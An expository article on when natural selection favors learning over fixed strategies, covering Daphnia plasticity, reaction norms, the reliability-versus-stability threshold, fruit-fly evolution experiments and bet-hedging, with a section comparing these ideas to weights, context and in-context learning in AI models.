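# The evolution of plasticity: when selection favors learners over fixed strategies, in organisms and in AI models

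## Plasticity, learning and selection: the basic ideas

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype (roughly, one set of inherited genes) to produce different traits or behavior in different environments. Learning is the form of plasticity that draws on experience. Most organisms are plastic in some respects and rigid in others, and evolutionary biologists have long asked when natural selection favors learners over fixed strategies, which produce the same behavior regardless of experience. The same question now applies to AI models, since a model's behavior depends partly on its training and partly on the input it receives in use.

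### The water flea and its helmet

An organism's genotype is the type of hereditary material it carries. In a sexually reproducing animal, this is mainly the DNA from its parents' egg and sperm. Its phenotype is the set of its characteristics, including its size, shape and behavior. The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced both words in 1909, in a book that grew out of his breeding experiments with beans. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) explains that different genotypes can produce the same phenotype and that one genotype can produce many phenotypes.

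The standard example of one genotype with several phenotypes is the water flea *Daphnia*, a small freshwater crustacean. It can reproduce without sex, so a biologist can raise genetically identical animals in different water. Predators release chemicals called kairomones, and in some species a young *Daphnia* that senses them grows a helmet, an extension of the exoskeleton over the head that makes it less likely to be eaten. *Daphnia as an Emerging Epigenetic Model Organism* describes an experiment in which Agrawal and colleagues put newly hatched animals in water with or without kairomones. The chemicals induced helmets, and removing the chemicals reduced them.

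Weiss, Leimann and Tollrian (2015), in *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala*, found that this species detects the predator cue with its first antennae. Animals whose first antennae were covered with underwater glue did not grow the protective crest that their uncovered relatives grew in the same water. They shed the glue at the next molt and had crests two molts later. Growing the defense only when a predator is around avoids its drawbacks the rest of the time.

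A genotype's *reaction norm* is the function that maps each environment or cue to the trait the genotype produces in response. The idea dates from 1909, when the German zoologist Richard Woltereck plotted the head height of *Daphnia* against nutrient level and got a different curve for each pure line (Peirson, *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*).

Carter, Lind and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of a predator-induced, nonlinear reaction norm*, measured such curves in detail. They took twelve clones of *Daphnia pulex*, a species that grows small spikes called neckteeth against midge larvae and gains 30–50% in survival by doing so. They exposed each clone to seven concentrations of predator extract, scored the neckteeth from 0 to 100, and fitted an S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is

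$$D(x) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{(T-x)/s}}$$

Here *D* is the amount of defense at cue concentration *x*, *M* is the clone's maximum defense, and *T* is the concentration that produces half of that maximum. *s* sets how gradual the change is, and a small *s* makes the response close to an on-off switch. Clones from a pond with midge larvae but no fish averaged *M* = 74, *T* = 0.13 microliters of extract per milliliter and *s* = 0.05. Clones from a pond that also held fish, against which neckteeth don't help, averaged *M* = 55, *T* = 0.42 and *s* = 0.08, and *T* varied widely among them.

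With those averages, the formula gives the two populations nearly alike scores in clean water, about 5 and 0.3, but scores of about 68 and 6 at 0.25 microliters. Someone who had raised the animals only in clean water could not have predicted this difference.

A genotype's rank in one environment also does not carry over to another. In the 1940s Clausen, Keck and Hiesey cut wild *Achillea* plants into three pieces each and grew the pieces at low, medium and high elevation in the Sierra Nevada. The genotype that grew tallest at the low site was the shortest at the middle site and the second tallest at the high one. Dietrich and DiMarco report no correlation between the plants' growth in the different environments.

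Plasticity is not always useful. A plant short of nitrogen grows less because it lacks the material. Schneider (2022), in *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity*, calls this passive plasticity and contrasts it with developmental responses that anticipate future conditions. She adds that it makes little sense to call a whole organism "plastic", because the same trait can respond to one factor and hold steady against another. *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* takes a more careful approach from Woltereck, treating the reaction norm itself as the thing that evolves. On this view, a reaction norm is useful only over a certain range of environments.

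### Fitness and selection

Natural selection is the difference in reproductive success between inherited variants. Suppose a strategy makes up a share *p* of a population, that its bearers leave *W* offspring each on average, and that the average over the whole population is *W̄*. In the next generation its share is

$$p' = \frac{pW}{\bar{W}}$$

A strategy becomes more common when its *W* is above average and rarer when its *W* is below average. "Strategy" here means any inherited way of behaving, which need not involve thought. A complete reaction norm or a method of learning can be a strategy.

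Fitness is the quantity that selection tends to increase. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, assign it to genotypes or strategies rather than to individuals, and treat the long-term growth rate of a lineage as often the right measure. Because growth multiplies, the geometric mean over generations matters more than the ordinary average. For example, if a lineage doubles in good years and falls to 0.4 of its size in bad ones, and the two alternate, its ordinary average is 1.2. But 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it loses a fifth of its numbers every two years, and a lineage that holds steady will outlast it. Field biologists rarely have data covering many generations, so they measure stand-ins such as survival, clutch size or energy gained from foraging.

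A strategy's fitness often also depends on how common it and its rivals are, which biologists call frequency dependence. The usual illustration is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes. Two animals contest a resource that adds *V* to fitness. A hawk fights until it is injured, which subtracts *C*, or the other backs down; a dove retreats from any attack. Two hawks average (*V* − *C*)/2 each, a hawk takes all of *V* from a dove, and two doves get *V*/2 each. If *V* is 2 and *C* is 4, a lone hawk among doves gets 2 while the doves get 1 from each other, so hawks spread when rare. Doves also spread when rare, because a lone dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks average −1. The two strategies have equal payoffs when a fraction *V*/*C* of the play is hawk, here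 one half. Maynard Smith called a strategy that rare mutants cannot displace once everyone follows it an *evolutionarily stable strategy*. Let π(a|b) be the payoff of playing a against b. Then σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, either π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ), or the two are equal and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ). Playing hawk with probability *V*/*C* meets the second condition. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

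### Fixed strategies, innate conditional responses and learning

The helmet is plastic, but *Daphnia* does not learn to grow it. The animal detects that predators are near and inherits its response to them. This is an *innate conditional response*, in which selection has supplied the rule and a cue triggers it. In learning, the individual acquires the right response rather than inheriting it, typically by trying things and repeating what works. Sticklebacks, for instance, get better at processing food by varying how they handle it and keeping the methods that succeed. Frankenhuis and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the two kinds of plasticity "cue-driven-switch plasticity" and "developmental selection". A fixed strategy involves neither cues nor trial and error. Their example is the zebra, which has stripes wherever it grows up.

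Reversible changes can come from either learning or inherited instructions. An animal that switches back and forth with the seasons, for example, may be following inherited instructions the whole time. An animal can also combine the two, relying on an inherited rule when the cues are clear and on trial and error when they are not. Learning itself depends on inherited traits. A learner needs a reward system, some internal way to score the results of its actions within its own lifetime, and selection shapes that system as it does other traits.

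These strategies are harder to tell apart by observation than to define. For example, three fish might each live in a tank where food always appears on the left, beside a blue stone. One has inherited a tendency to swim left, and another a tendency to swim toward blue. The third has inherited neither, but when young it tried both sides and kept to the one with food. By the time an observer sees them, all three swim left every time, and more observations in the same tank will not distinguish them. The observer could easily mistake the learner for a fixed fish, or the reverse.

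We can find out by moving the stone or the food. If the stone moves to the right and the food stays put, the fish with the inherited color rule follows the stone. If the food moves and the stone stays, the learner misses a few meals and then changes sides, while the other two keep swimming left. A single trial can mislead, because the learner might have learned to follow the stone. It would then go the wrong way at first, like the fish with the color rule, and only repeated trials would show it giving up the habit.

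Grenier, Barre and Litrico (2016) point out in *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection* that two genotypes can show the same best phenotype in one environment even though only one reached it through plasticity. To tell which one did, a researcher has to compare each genotype's phenotype in that environment with its average over a range of environments. If the phenotype is close to that average, plasticity was not responsible.

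In the *Daphnia* experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, young that had never been exposed to kairomones still had helmets if their mothers had been exposed. An observer who saw only those young, in clean water, might wrongly conclude that the helmet was a fixed trait. Carter and colleagues guarded against such maternal effects by testing offspring of mothers from the third laboratory generation.

### Two timescales of adaptation

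A lineage can therefore adapt in two ways. Between generations, selection changes how common each genotype is. Within a lifetime, a plastic individual changes its phenotype while its genotype stays the same. Plastic change can be much faster. The crests that Weiss and colleagues studied appeared within 48 hours of the animals sensing the predator, whereas selection cannot act faster than the animals breed. Strong selection for one trait value also tends to remove genetic variation, while a population that adjusts plastically can keep its variation, as Grenier and colleagues note, and may need it later.

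Whether selection favors fixed traits, inherited rules for responding to conditions, or learning depends largely on how fast the environment changes. When the environment stays nearly constant for many generations, selection can produce a fixed trait that suits it. When conditions vary but come in only a few kinds, inherited rules like those of *Daphnia* can cover them. Selection favors learning, roughly, when the best action changes too much between generations for inheritance to keep up, but slowly enough within a lifetime for past experience to be a guide.

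Over generations, selection shapes the mechanisms that let animals learn within their lifetimes. How animals use those mechanisms affects which of them reproduce, and so feeds back into selection.

### The counterparts in AI

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, apply these ideas to the type of neural network behind current language models. They compare a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to a genotype. They compare the context, the text and other material the model is given when it produces an answer, to the environmental cue. A model with fixed weights gives different outputs in different contexts, much as one *Daphnia* genotype gives different body shapes in different water. In-context learning, a change in output caused by the context alone, then corresponds to plasticity, and in-weights learning, a change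 caused by updating the weights, corresponds to genetic evolution. They then tested the parallel in small models.

To follow models after release, the comparison needs a few more terms.

| Biology | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights |
| Environmental cue | Context |
| Adjustment within a lifetime | In-context learning |
| Experience retained during life | Stored memory: notes saved from one session and loaded into the context of later ones |
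| Change in the genotype | Training, including fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) |
| Generation | Model generation: a released version that a successor later replaces, built partly from its data, code or outputs |

Some of these pairings are rough. The helmet is an innate conditional response, whereas in-context learning is supposed to be learning, and a context can trigger either process. A model that switches to French on request is probably using a response acquired in training, while one that works out an unfamiliar notation from four examples in its context is closer to the stickleback. Fine-tuning changes the "genotype", but a developer can do it while the model is in service, whereas no animal gets new genes throughout its body partway through life. A generation can also be defined in different ways. Ku and colleagues compare evolution to the steps of a single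 training run, but the question of whether successive models are becoming stronger learners concerns whole releases.

The comparison is even looser in how variation arises. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would help the organism, and even a plant breeder, who decides which variants to keep, has to wait for useful ones to appear. In AI training, engineers choose the data and the objective, and the training algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight should reduce the error. Something like selection happens among AI models, because developers drop some candidates and build on others, and customers move to the products they prefer. But for these models, "selection favors learners" is a claim about what developers and customers reward, and it needs evidence separate from the evidence about organisms.

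Copying also differs between organisms and AI models. Every copy of a released model can have exactly the same weights, like the members of a *Daphnia* clone. A tester can therefore put the same "genotype" through thousands of contexts and trace its reaction norm. But selection among these copies has no inherited differences to act on, and they all share any flaw in the weights. When copies behave differently in use, the causes are mostly their contexts and memories, along with the randomness that many systems use in generating text.

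What an animal learns is normally lost when it dies, unless others have copied it. Effects like the helmets of *Daphnia* young whose mothers were exposed to predator cues are a limited exception. AI developers can train a new model on records of how people used the old one, or on the old one's outputs, so something the old model learned from its users can be in its successor's weights within months. They can also copy the old model's stored memory to the new one in full.

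## When learning beats a fixed strategy

Dunlap and Stephens note in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (2016) that learning is traditionally explained as a way for animals to adapt to a changing environment. Inherited habits go out of date when the environment changes, but learned habits can too.

Suppose a bee can visit blue or yellow flowers, and only one color has nectar. If that color is always blue, a bee with an inherited taste for blue has no need to learn. If the color changes at random from year to year but stays the same all summer, the inherited taste is right only half the time, while a bee that samples both colors on its first day can choose the right one for the rest of its life. If the nectar moves at random between the colors from one visit to the next, past visits don't help a bee predict where it will be, and the bee with the fixed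 taste avoids the effort of learning.

The behavioral ecologist David Stephens modeled persistence between generations and persistence within a lifetime as separate quantities in a 1991 paper, *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning*. Not all theorists have kept to this distinction. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) compared a number of models in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* and found that "change" means markedly different things across them, which makes their predictions hard to compare or to test on real animals.

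### The threshold

*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) reduces the problem to two numbers. An animal chooses between two actions, one of which is best. The *stability* of the best action, *f*, is the probability that the action favored in past generations is still best. The *reliability* of experience, *r*, is the probability that the animal's own experience points to the best action. Both numbers can be treated as at least 0.5, because an animal that would be wrong more often than right can do the opposite.

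Count a right choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An animal with a fixed strategy always does what suited its ancestors, so it averages *f*. A learner does what its experience suggests, so it averages *r* minus the cost of learning, *c*. Learning pays when

$$r - c > f, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad r - f > c$$

When the color that marks nectar changes at random each year but stays the same all summer, *f* is 0.5 and *r* is close to 1, so learning is favored unless it carries a very large fitness penalty. When the color changes at random between visits, *r* also falls to 0.5, and even a small penalty favors the fixed strategy. A less stable world therefore favors learners if it mainly lowers *f*, and fixed strategies if it mainly lowers *r*. If it lowers both equally, the balance does not change.

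It might seem that a cleverer animal could beat both strategies by weighing its experience against its inherited expectation. With a single experience, it can't. Call the ancestral action A and the other one B, and suppose experience points to B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B really is the best action is

$$P(\text{B is best} \mid \text{experience points to B}) = \frac{(1-f)\,r}{(1-f)\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

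The numerator is the probability that B is best and the experience is right. The second term in the denominator is the probability that A is best and the experience is wrong. B is more likely to be best if (1 − *f*)*r* > *f*(1 − *r*). Multiplying out gives *r* − *fr* > *f* − *fr*, which simplifies to *r* > *f*. If the experience points to A instead, it agrees with the inherited expectation, so the choice is A either way. An ideal reasoner would therefore follow experience when *r* is above *f* and ignore it when *r* is below *f*.

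For example, let *f* be 0.9 and *r* be 0.8. When experience points to B, the products are 0.08 for B and 0.18 for A, so the chance that B is best is only 31%. The animal should stay with A, although an observer might conclude that it cannot learn from a cue that is right four times out of five. If the errors are independent, two such experiences in a row raise the chance to 64%, and the animal should switch. The second experience adds little if whatever made the first one misleading also affected it.

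The length of an animal's life matters too, because a learner starts without experience. Suppose *f* is 0.7, *r* is 0.9 and learning reduces the payoff of each decision by 0.1, including the first. The learner uses an inherited preference for its first decision and is right with probability 0.7. After *n* decisions, the total payoff is on average 0.7*n* for the fixed strategy and 0.7 + 0.9(*n* − 1) − 0.1*n* for the learner. The last column of the table adds a learner with no inherited preference, which has to guess the first time.

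| Decisions in a lifetime | Fixed strategy | Learner with inherited first choice | Learner that guesses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

The learner with an inherited first choice breaks even at two decisions and wins from three. In general, it wins when

$$n > \frac{r-f}{r-f-c}$$

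provided that *r* − *f* is larger than *c*. Raising the cost to 0.15 moves the break-even point from two decisions to four, and at 0.2 the learner never catches up, however long it lives. The learner that has to guess breaks even only at four decisions, so a good inherited starting point is worth having even for an animal that will soon replace it.

### Experiments with fruit flies

Biologists can compare related species from stable and changeable habitats to see which learn better. But as Dunlap and colleagues point out, such comparisons require assumptions about an evolutionary past that nobody observed. Another approach is to set the conditions in a laboratory and let a population evolve under them.

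In an experiment published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) under conditions that favored learning. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes the method. The flies descended from 2,000 that the researchers' group had caught in Basel, and formed eight experimental and eight control populations. In every generation, 150 flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes to lay eggs on, one of orange jelly and one of pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the experimental populations' dishes also contained quinine, a bitter chemical. The researchers then replaced both dishes with fresh ones without quinine. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavor that had not contained quinine, so a fly that still avoided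 the formerly bitter flavor hours later would leave more descendants.

The quinine was in the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in the orange in even-numbered ones, so a fixed taste for either fruit was right half the time. A fly that did well because of an inherited taste for orange passed that taste to offspring that needed to choose pineapple. The control populations went through the same alternation without quinine, so they had nothing to learn from.

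From about generation 15 of the 51 in the published experiment, the experimental flies showed a marked ability to avoid the flavor that had been bitter hours earlier. Mery and Kawecki traced the change to both faster learning and better memory, and could rule out some other explanations. The flies had not become more sensitive to quinine, since they laid only about 2% of their eggs on the bitter dish from the first generation onward. Nor had they become better at telling the two flavors apart. The improvement also carried over to foods they had never encountered, so they had not simply evolved a special response to orange and pineapple.

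Mery and Kawecki's experiment is stronger evidence than one in which a breeder tests every animal and keeps the best learners, because a breeder's selection spreads learning whatever its drawbacks. Their flies could also have left more offspring by laying more eggs on both dishes, so better learning could spread only if its benefit outweighed any loss in eggs. Mery later measured such losses in the same populations. An insecticide accident wiped out one experimental and one control population around generation 27, and selection stopped for several generations while others recovered.

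In the two-action model's terms, however, *f* was 0.5 and *r* was 1, the most favorable conditions for learning. A fly could still forget or fail to make the connection, but the quinine was always a reliable signal. The result shows that learning can evolve when it is useful, but not at what point it stops being useful.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009) went further by varying *f* and *r* separately. When flies choose where to lay eggs, an experimenter can set *f* by changing how often the same choice is right across generations, and *r* by changing how often the flies' experience points to the right choice. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that the populations evolved for 30 generations, and that the interaction of *f* and *r* determined whether learning or non-learning evolved.

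The threshold implies that the effects of *r* and *f* on selection for learning depend on each other. Raising *r* from 0.6 to 0.8 should make no difference where *f* is 0.9, but should lead selection to favor learning where *f* is 0.7 and the cost is below 0.1. If change in general favored learning, a low *f* should have favored it whatever *r* was. The flies' evolution fits the threshold's pattern, but it doesn't establish that the boundary lies exactly at *r* − *f* = *c*, which would require measuring the cost of learning on the same scale as the benefit. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) found that learning also evolved in flies for which the same choice was always right, contrary to the simple model.

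Few groups have run experiments of this kind, and Dunlap's evolved fly populations can no longer be tested. They died out when the pandemic closed her lab, according to the lab's website, Cognition on the Wing.

An experiment with seed beetles supports the part of the argument about *r*, though within one lifetime rather than over generations. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, females searched an arena for seeds that other beetles had not infested, in five consecutive runs. Females with a reliable cue found the good seeds sooner, improved faster from run to run, and laid more eggs than females with an unreliable cue or none.

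### Prepared learning

Animals learn some things more easily than others. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet-tasting drink if it made them ill, but not if they received a foot shock with it. *Origins of Knowledge* notes that rats more easily connect sights and sounds with shocks. The review also mentions birds that learn more readily to try another place after finding food than to return to the same one. This makes sense for nectar-drinking birds, since they have just emptied the flower.

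Psychologists call this *prepared learning* and usually explain it by the species' past. For a rat's ancestors, taste was a good guide to which foods were poisonous but a poor guide to what might hurt their feet. But one can invent such an explanation for almost any result after seeing it. Aimee Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2014) that earlier explanations had been "Monday morning quarterbacking".

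The threshold makes a testable prediction because cues can differ in reliability. Suppose two actions have been equally good in the past, so *f* is 0.5, while odor points to the right one 90% of the time and color 60% of the time. Either cue alone beats the inherited guess. But when the two disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the odor is right (0.9 × 0.4 against 0.1 × 0.6). An animal that can smell should therefore follow the odor every time, and it gains nothing from learning about colors. Selection should favor learning about odors in this population and learning about colors in one where the reliabilities are reversed.

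Dunlap and Stephens tested this in *Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning* (2014). They exposed flies to quinine paired with odors or colors and varied how reliable each pairing was. They used every combination of odor and color reliability levels to separate the effects of the two cues. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable odors learned better about odors than about colors, and flies from populations with reliable colors did the reverse, as Dunlap-Lehtilä had predicted.

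These populations all belonged to the same species and started with much the same senses and brains, so differences in which cues were reliable for their ancestors can produce differences in what they learn easily. This makes the usual explanation of the rats' behavior more credible, but the evidence about rats is still indirect, because no one recorded their ancestors' experience of tastes and shocks.

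### Relaxing the assumptions

The two-action model leaves out a good deal, but its rule can still hold when there are more than two actions. Suppose an insect can feed on ten kinds of plant, and that when the ancestral plant isn't the best, each of the other nine is equally likely to be. Suppose also that when experience is wrong, it is equally likely to point to any of the nine wrong plants. The factors of one ninth then cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the insect should still follow its experience when *r* is above *f*. Both numbers can be much lower than 0.5. If the ancestral plant is best 20% of the time (*f* = 0.2) and experience is right 40% of the time (*r* = 0.4), selection can favor learning even though the learner makes the wrong choice most of the time.

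The experience is harder to acquire when there are more actions to choose from, though. An insect that tries plants in random order makes an average of 4.5 wrong attempts before finding the right one among ten, compared with 0.5 when there are only two.

Mistakes also differ in how much they cost. Take the earlier case where *f* was 0.9 and *r* was 0.8, and let A be "keep feeding" and B be "flee". After an alarm, the chance that a predator is really there is 31%. If ignoring a predator costs ten times as much as fleeing from nothing, staying has an expected cost of 3.1 and fleeing one of 0.69. The animal should flee, although *r* is below *f*. In general, let *L*<sub>A</sub> be the loss from choosing B when A is best, and *L*<sub>B</sub> the loss from choosing A when B is best. The animal should follow an experience that points to B if

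$$(1-f)\,r\,L_B > f\,(1-r)\,L_A$$

This reduces to *r* > *f* only when the two losses are equal. When they differ, it can be best to ignore even a very reliable cue. For example, an animal that has always avoided red berries may do best to keep avoiding them, even after good evidence that they are safe, if a mistake would kill it.

The model also treats the penalty for learning as fixed. In practice, much of the penalty comes from exploration and depends on what the animal gives up while it explores. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) simulates this in foragers that feed in patches and use up the food as they go. A forager leaves a patch when finding one more unit of food takes longer than a threshold time, τ. If the rest of the habitat is rich, τ should be short, because better patches are available elsewhere.

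The fixed foragers in the simulation inherit the best single value of τ. The learners inherit a starting value and adjust it after every patch:

$$\tau_{p+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tau_p + \gamma\,\frac{1}{k}\left(v + \sum_{j=1}^{k} n_j\right)$$

Here τ<sub>*p*</sub> is the threshold in patch *p*, *k* is the number of food units the forager found there, *n<sub>j</sub>* is the time it took to find each, and *v* is the travel time. The learning factor, γ, sets how much weight the latest patch gets. If γ is 0, the learner never adjusts and is the same as a fixed forager. The model has no separate penalty for learning, but gathering information makes a learner travel more and sometimes leave a good patch too early. For each set of conditions, the researchers simulated 2,000 foragers over a season of 4,000 time steps.

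When the average amount of food stayed constant, learning had no value. When food became more plentiful during the season, learners did better than the fixed threshold. They sampled many patches early, when food was scarce and they had little to lose, and used what they had learned when food was abundant. When food declined over the season, the fixed threshold did better, even though the habitat was changing in this case too. Learners had to explore when food was most plentiful, and could use the information only when there was little left to gain. In the two-action model, *r* and *f* would not distinguish these two cases if *c* were constant.

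Eliassen and colleagues also found that learning tends to give the most accurate estimates of the habitat when patches are alike and conditions are steady, but an inherited threshold does just as well there. Rapid change makes accurate estimates more valuable but harder to form. The best learning factor rises with the speed of change, because old experiences soon become misleading. It generally falls when patches vary or food arrives irregularly, because the forager then needs to average over more experiences.

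When food is irregular, even a forager's judgment of its current patch can do it more harm than good. The researchers compare an arctic fox that finds a dead reindeer in the snow with the same fox hunting on a bird cliff months later. The fox gets a large meal from the carcass but learns little about where to find the next one, while on the cliff it can learn from frequent catches which parts are worth visiting. In the simulations with large, rare food items, foragers that judged a patch by their recent success sometimes did worse than foragers that stayed for a fixed time, because they mistook bad luck for a bad patch and left too soon.

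Where learning helped, animals using the simple updating rule did nearly as well as animals given free, perfect information about the average habitat. Eliassen and colleagues see more room for improvement in judging individual patches, for example by using smells or the behavior of other animals. However, they compared learning with a single fixed threshold, and a fixed strategy could be more elaborate. Every simulated season under given conditions follows the same trend, so an animal that inherited a separate threshold for each date could do as well as one with perfect information about the habitat, without sampling. This strategy would fail if the trend differed from year to year. Eliassen and colleagues left out variation between years, which is partly why they consider their estimates of the value of learning conservative.

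## How plastic to be: noisy cues, speed of change and bet-hedging

In the two-action model, an animal either follows its experience or ignores it, but many traits vary by degree, so an animal can also respond partway. For example, a bird might time its laying so that its chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful. Caterpillars usually come early after a warm start to the spring, but warmth doesn't predict their timing exactly. If the warmth suggests that caterpillars will come ten days earlier than average, should the bird lay ten days early, five days early, or on its usual date?

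### The best slope

Biologists often model this choice with a straight-line reaction norm:

$$z = a + bx$$

Here *z* is the trait (the laying date) and *x* is the cue. Both are measured in days from the long-term average, so *x* is −10 when the warmth predicts that caterpillars will appear ten days early. The elevation, *a*, is the laying date in an average year, and the slope, *b*, is how strongly the bird responds to the cue. A bird with a slope of 0 has a fixed strategy, and a bird with a slope of 1 follows the cue completely.

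Let θ be the optimum, the laying date that would turn out best. Kuijper and Hoyle (2015), in *When to rely on maternal effects and when on phenotypic plasticity?*, use a fitness function that falls away from the optimum in a bell curve and includes a cost of plasticity. Without its term for maternal effects, it is

$$W = \exp\left(-\frac{(z-\theta)^2}{2\omega_z^2} - \frac{b^2}{2\omega_b^2}\right)$$

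A mismatch lowers fitness only slightly when ω<sub>*z*</sub>² is large, and plasticity itself lowers fitness only slightly when ω<sub>*b*</sub>² is large. The loss from plasticity depends on the slope the bird inherits, so it occurs even in average years.

Since growth multiplies over generations, the best slope is the one with the highest average logarithm of fitness. If *a* equals the average optimum, that average is

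$$-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) - 2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,x) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{2\omega_z^2} - \frac{b^2}{2\omega_b^2}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \omega_z^2/\omega_b^2}$$

If plasticity carries no fitness penalty, the last term disappears and *b* is the slope of the regression line that predicts the optimum from the cue. Tufto (2015), in *Genetic evolution, plasticity and bet-hedging as adaptive responses*, credits this result to Gavrilets and Scheiner.

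Suppose the optimum has a variance of 1 and the cue equals the optimum plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The covariance is then 1 and the variance of the cue is 2, so the best slope is 0.5 and the bird should lay five days early. Its average squared mismatch is 0.5, compared with 1 for a bird that either ignores the cue or follows it completely. If plasticity itself reduces fitness and ω<sub>*z*</sub>²/ω<sub>*b*</sub>² is 2, the best slope falls to 0.25.

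A bird whose plasticity carries no fitness penalty would also have a best slope of 0.25 if its cue had a noise variance of 3. So a biologist who measures that slope in the field can't tell from it alone whether the cue is noisy or plasticity carries a large fitness penalty. Even with a perfect cue, the best slope is only a third when the cost ratio is 2.

A cue can also be accurate when the animal senses it but out of date by the time selection acts. Tufto models an environment whose correlation with its own past fades steadily. If the correlation across one generation is 0.25 and selection acts half a generation after the trait develops, the correlation over that gap is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. Without other complications, the best slope is again 0.5. In the regular cycles that Kuijper and Hoyle simulated, a lag of half a generation reduced the slope toward zero as the cycles became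 faster. With a lag of 0.9 generations, the slope became negative under fast change, because high values during development tended to be followed by low values at selection.

### Bet-hedging

Maximizing the average logarithm of fitness is the same as maximizing geometric mean fitness, so a strategy with a high arithmetic mean can still lose. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common and come in random order. A wet-year specialist's population multiplies by 2 in wet years and by 0.4 in dry ones, and a dry-year specialist's does the reverse. Each has an arithmetic mean of 1.2 but a geometric mean of √0.8, or about 0.89 a year, so both populations shrink over the long run.

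A genotype that produces half its offspring as each type multiplies by 1.2 every year, whatever the weather. After twenty years, ten with each kind of weather, it has about 38 times its original numbers, while either specialist has fallen to about 11% of its own. The genotype has to produce the mixture again in every generation. If the two specialists lived side by side and bred true, both lineages would still shrink.

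Philippi and Seger (1989), in *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited*, describe bet-hedging as a trade-off between the mean and variance of fitness, and trace the name to a commentary by Slatkin. When the two kinds of year are equally common, the even mixture has the same average fitness as a specialist. If 60% of years are wet, the wet-year specialist averages 1.36 and the mixture 1.2. But the specialist's long-run growth is only 2<sup>0.6</sup> × 0.4<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.05, so the mixture grows faster over the long run despite its lower average.

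Biologists call such a mixture *diversifying* bet-hedging. The usual example is desert plants whose seeds germinate at random times, so at least some come up in a good year. In *conservative* bet-hedging, every individual has the same cautious phenotype. A cautious phenotype that multiplied by 1.1 in both wet and dry years would outgrow either specialist in the long run, but not the even mixture.

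### Independent and shared errors

Plastic individuals can do better than the mixture if their cues are good enough, but how much better depends on whether they err in the same years. Suppose each individual becomes the wet-year or dry-year type according to a cue that is right with probability *r* = 0.6. If individuals err independently, about 60% of a large lineage is right every year, and the lineage grows by a factor of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.36 a year. If they all respond to the same signal, the whole lineage is right in 60% of years and wrong in the rest, and its long-run growth factor is only about 1.05 a year, the same as the specialist's when 60% of years are wet.

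| Cue reliability, *r* | Growth with independent errors | Growth with shared errors | Even mixture that ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.68 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

If errors are independent across individuals, following any cue that is better than chance beats the mixture, as long as plasticity doesn't itself reduce fitness. If errors are shared, the cue has to be right about 68% of the time. Testing individuals one at a time would not show whether their errors are independent or shared, because each individual is right equally often in both cases.

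Donaldson Matasci (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, gives the general rule that a population grows at the arithmetic mean fitness when variation is between individuals, but at the geometric mean over the long term when variation affects the whole population. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, accordingly treat bet-hedging as a trade-off among the mean of fitness, its variance, and the correlation between individuals' fitness.

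This complicates the rule that selection favors learning when *r* exceeds *f* by enough to offset the burden of learning, because that rule compares simple averages. Individuals that inherit the same fixed strategy are all wrong in the same years. With these payoffs, a fixed strategy that is right in a random 65% of years grows by a factor of 1.14 a year. Learners that are right only 60% of the time, but err independently, grow by a factor of 1.36 a year, not counting the burden of learning.

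A genotype can also hedge against a shared cue by having only some of its offspring follow it. If the cue is right in 60% of years (*r* = 0.6), the genotype does best when 65% of its offspring follow the cue and 35% do the opposite. It then multiplies by 1.44 in years when the cue is right and by 0.96 when it is wrong, or by about 1.22 a year in the long run. That is slightly better than ignoring the cue and much better than having all the offspring follow it. Once the cue is right in at least five years out of six, all the offspring should follow it.

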